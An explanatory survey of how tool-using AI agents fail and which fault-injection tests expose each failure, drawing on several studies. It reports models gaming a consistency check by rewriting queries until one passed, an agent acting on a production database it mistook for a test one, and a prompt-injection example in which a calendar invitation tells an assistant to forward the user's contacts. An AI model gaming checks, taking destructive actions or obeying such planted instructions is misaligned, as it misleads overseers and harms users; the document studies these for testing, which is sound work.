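Huang, Malwe and Wang (2026), in *When Agents Fail to Act*, classified errors on a business task. Fourteen models matched invoices against a database using three tools, one to read documents, one to query the database and one to update it. The classification has four types of error for each tool, which makes 12 categories. Adding up the published counts for all 14 models gives 5,860 errors:

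| Type of error | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did not make a usable call | 5,447 | 93% |
| The call had wrong arguments | 399 | 7% |
| The tool returned an error | 8 | 0.1% |
| The tool's result caused a later failure | 6 | 0.1% |

Injected results imitate only the cases in the last two rows. The tools in this experiment worked reliably, so the counts don't show how often tools fail in real use.

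The first row combines two kinds of mistake. Huang and colleagues read 200 of these failures from three small models. In about 68%, the agent wrote an answer instead of calling the tool. One model, for example, stated a payment amount when it should have queried the database. In the other 32%, the agent tried to call a tool but got the name, parameters or format wrong. Tests with malformed arguments cover part of that 32% and none of the 68%.

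Weak models made nearly all of these errors, while GPT-4.1 and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 made none. But Qwen2.5 at the same size skipped the tool in 12% of the *ToolFailBench* tasks, so a larger model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A likely reason for the difference is that a model can't recall a stranger's invoice, but it may try to answer a medical or legal question from memory.

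### The wrong tool or the wrong record

An agent can also make a valid call to a working tool that is the wrong one for the task. Zhou and colleagues provoked this by changing the names and descriptions of tools. In some tasks they added a similar tool whose name ended in "Budget" or "Fast", and models chose it even though its description listed a higher cost. These changes reduced accuracy by about 40 points on average, compared with about 30 for an error on the first call. OpenAI's o4-mini lost 33 points.

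Injecting bad arguments or bad results would not reveal this weakness, because the agent makes its mistake before the call, when it chooses the wrong tool. That tool accepts its arguments and returns a true answer to a question the user did not ask. A tester can expose the weakness by altering the list of tools that the agent reads at the start, which makes the list a third place to inject faults. Faults in the tool list also occur in practice. Zhou and colleagues cite a bug report in which two MCP servers offered tools with the same name and OpenAI's agent software froze.

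Some agent failures have causes other than the tool list. *FAMA* (2026) describes an agent that starts a return when the customer wants an exchange, although the context makes the customer's intention clear. It also describes agents that pick the wrong item from a long or poorly structured tool result. The result is correct and the next call is correctly formatted, but the call is for the wrong order.

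Testing a tool on its own can't reveal that an agent chose the wrong target. Suppose a tester asks a `delete_event` tool to delete event 4417, and the tool passes by deleting it. If an agent makes the same call for a user who wanted to cancel event 4416, the error is detectable only from the user's request, which the tool test doesn't include. Claude Opus 5 made a severe mistake of the same kind when it mistook a production database for a test one.

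A validator can catch arguments that break the schema, but not those with the right type and the wrong value. Researchers who label failures by hand can distinguish the two, and *ToolMATH* (2026) gives each its own label.

Calls that don't fit the real environment are common even in successful runs. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 runs by coding agents and found at least one such call in 1,931 of them (43.9%). The share was 46.6% among failed runs and 32.3% among runs that solved the problem. An agent that requests a file that doesn't exist usually gets an error, and with it a chance to correct itself, but it gets no such warning when it requests the wrong file and that file exists.

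### Misread requests, lost goals and gamed checks

The next few failures start with the user's request. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed a taxonomy called MAST from 150 transcripts of systems in which several agents work together. It has 14 kinds of failure in three groups, and the human annotators agreed closely on the labels (a kappa of 0.88). The full dataset has more than 1,600 transcripts from seven systems. These are the shares for some of the 14 kinds, as *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists them:

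| Kind of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Repeats steps without progress | 15.7% |
| Acts against its own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| Disobeys explicit task instructions | 11.8% |
| Checks the result but wrongly approves it | 9.1% |
| Checks the result partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| Does not ask about an unclear request | 6.8% |
| Stops too early | 6.2% |
| Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
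| Withholds information from another agent | 0.8% |

None of the 14 kinds of failure is a broken tool. This is partly because of what the taxonomy was for, so it isn't evidence that broken tools are rare. Fault injection can still expose some of the failures in the table. Returning a wrong value without an error message tests whether an agent checks its results, and a permanent error may cause the agent to repeat steps.

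Interface fault injection is much less useful for misread and unclear requests. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, cites a study in which models tended to make up a missing value instead of asking the user for it. If someone asks for a meeting with Anna and the address book has two Annas, an agent that guesses will send a valid invitation even if it picks the wrong one. The calendar can't detect that mistake, and corrupting its reply would test how the agent handles a bad reply instead.

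Agents usually lose track of a goal over time. *FAMA* describes agents in long conversations that forget part of what the user asked for, or focus on the latest tool call and finish early. For example, a user might say at the start that no meeting may begin before ten, and twenty calls later the agent books one for nine. Each call is valid on its own, so only a check against the first message would catch the error.

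Taxonomies don't always separate the failures that fault injection misses from tool faults. *SING* (2026) has a category for runs in which the agent had all the necessary tools and used them correctly but still failed. It includes failures where the agent forgot a user's condition, but also timeouts and unavailable servers. A total for this category would combine failures that fault injection finds easily with failures it can't find at all.

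Gaming a check means passing it without doing the work it is supposed to measure. In Dip and colleagues' tests of SilentGuard, for example, some models kept changing their query until one passed the consistency check. The service was faulty, but the injected fault alone would not have revealed the problem. The researchers could recognise the wrong answers because they knew the true count, which neither the agent nor the harness had access to.

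Graders that use a language model have similar loopholes. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, runs with almost no appropriate tool use earned 5% of all task-fulfillment points when faults were off and 16% when faults were on. Nothing suggests that these agents were trying to raise their scores. But if a developer trained an agent against the same judge, the agent could learn that it often doesn't need its tools to get a good grade.

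### Breakdowns between agents

MAST classifies 32.3% of failures as inter-agent misalignment. The name is a little misleading, because most of these failures involve an agent drifting from its task or acting against its own reasoning, which a single agent working alone can also do. The clearest failures of cooperation, ignoring another agent's input and withholding information from it, together account for only 2.7% of all failures.

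A fault in a tool result wouldn't normally expose failures to share information between agents, since agents often exchange messages without using a tool. If one agent calls another as a tool, a tester can corrupt the second agent's reply in the usual way, as in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. This tests whether the first agent believes the corrupted reply, but not whether two agents that each work correctly will share what they know.

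These breakdowns are also hard to trace. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), when groups of agents get a wrong answer, the run often finishes without a clear error signal, and language models that judge the same answers may disagree about the cause. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) found that failures in two hand-built systems, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, were usually decided early, when the coordinating agent planned the task and assigned the work. For Magentic-One, automatic attribution identified the deciding step in only 8% of early failures, compared with 52% of late ones.

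Counting how often a pattern appears in failed runs alone can't show that it causes failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studied only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often successful groups communicate just as badly. The *StateMirror* figures show why successful runs are needed for comparison. Ungrounded calls appeared in almost half of the failed runs, but also in a third of the successful ones.

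### Failures that need a sequence

Most interface tests make one call from a clean starting state. *Robustness Evaluation of Software Systems through Fault Injection* (Di Leo, 2013) investigated what such tests miss in a Linux-based operating system for aircraft. Di Leo ran 32,191 Ballista tests on nine system calls, first on an otherwise idle system and then while 16 other tasks read and wrote files on a disk partition that was three-quarters full. Both runs used the same bad arguments.

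The number of Aborts stayed at 339, but Restarts rose from 0 to 48, 40 of them from `open()`, the function that opens a file. Most of the Restarts resulted from failed attempts to obtain memory or disk space. Di Leo did not call them defects, since stopping a program may be a reasonable response to a shortage. But they show that the same bad argument can have a different outcome on a busy system.

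The busy system also ran code that the quiet one never reached, and coverage rose by about 15 percentage points in the files that changed most. One newly covered section handled a cache that had filled up again while a task was waiting to use it, which the kernel's programmers had called a "nasty case" in a comment.

A second method, SABRINE, chooses the moment of injection. It works in four steps:

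1. It records the calls between parts of the operating system during normal work.
2. It groups similar sequences of calls.
3. It builds a model of the system's states from each group.
4. It makes a memory request fail once at each relevant point in the model.

Di Leo compared SABRINE with random injection on two file systems. SABRINE needed 77 tests in total to find two serious defects. Random injection found the same two defects using 1,000 tests on each file system. On one file system, only 2 of the 1,000 random tests triggered one of the defects, so a shorter random campaign would probably have missed it.

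An agent's behaviour depends on the whole conversation as well as on the records behind the tools, so it has more state than a file system. Suppose a user asks to move a meeting from Tuesday to Wednesday. The agent deletes the Tuesday event and then discovers that Wednesday is full. Both tools worked, but the user has lost the meeting. Separate tests of `delete_event` and `create_event` would pass, because the mistake is in the order of the calls.

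The order also changes how much harm a fault can do. If the calendar goes offline just after the agent deletes the old meeting, the user is left with no meeting, whereas an outage before the deletion leaves the old one in place. Zhou and colleagues always injected their errors at the first call, which makes models easier to compare but misses faults that occur after the agent has changed something. A tester could borrow SABRINE's idea by recording normal runs, sorting the calls by what the agent has already changed, and injecting one fault at each stage.

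### Accidents and attackers

Tool results can also contain instructions for the agent. An attacker might write in a calendar invitation that the assistant should forward the user's contacts to a certain address. Random corruption is extremely unlikely to produce such a sentence. If an injector picks eight words at random from a list of 1,000, the chance that they form one particular instruction is 1 in 10²⁴.

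Running more random tests doesn't show that an agent can withstand an attacker. If 1,000 independent random faults cause no harmful action, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such faults would cause one. That estimate is useful for accidents of the same kind, but it doesn't apply to an attacker, who doesn't pick inputs at random and can keep rewriting the message until it works. Iannillo and colleagues inject only accidental faults, and Zhu and colleagues leave malicious injections to future work.

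Fault injection tools can also test how agents handle attacks, if someone writes the attacks. Four of the twelve fault types in Mazumder and Lia's AgentCheck are attacks. Of the agents they tested, Llama 3.3 70B did best on attacks but worst on bad data, so an agent's score on one may not predict its score on the other.

### Which tests expose which failures

In the table below, E marks entries based on a published experiment or documented case, and R marks entries based on reasoning. "No" means the injected fault would not normally reveal the failure.

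| Failure | Bad arguments | Explicit errors | Silent wrong values | Oracle needed | Other test that would find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory without a tool call | No (R) | No (E) | No (E) | Log of calls, and a check that the answer uses the returned value (E) | Working tool that returns a value the model would not guess (E) |
| Wrong tool | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) | Correct tool for each task (E) | Misleading or duplicate names in the tool list (E) |
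| Right tool, wrong record | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) | Comparison of the final records with the request (E) | Long tool results with several similar records (R) |
| Misread or unclear request | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) | Statement of what the user meant (R) | Requests with a necessary detail removed (E) |
| Lost goal or forgotten condition | No (R) | Sometimes, if recovery takes many steps (R) | No (R) | Check of every condition in the request (R) | Long conversations with a condition near the start (R) |
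| Gamed check | No (R) | No (R) | Sometimes (E) | Correct answer hidden from the agent (E) | Tasks with a check that an agent can pass without doing the work (R) |
| Breakdown between agents | No (R) | Sometimes (R) | Sometimes, if one agent calls another as a tool (E) | People who read the transcripts (E) | Tasks that split necessary information between agents (R) |
| Failure that needs a sequence | Only from the right state (E, operating systems) | Only from the right state (E, operating systems) | Only from the right state (R) | Comparison of the final records with the request (R) | Faults injected at each stage of a recorded run (E for operating systems, R for agents) |
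| Obeying an attacker's instructions | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) | Check for actions the user did not request (R) | Attacks written for the purpose (E) |
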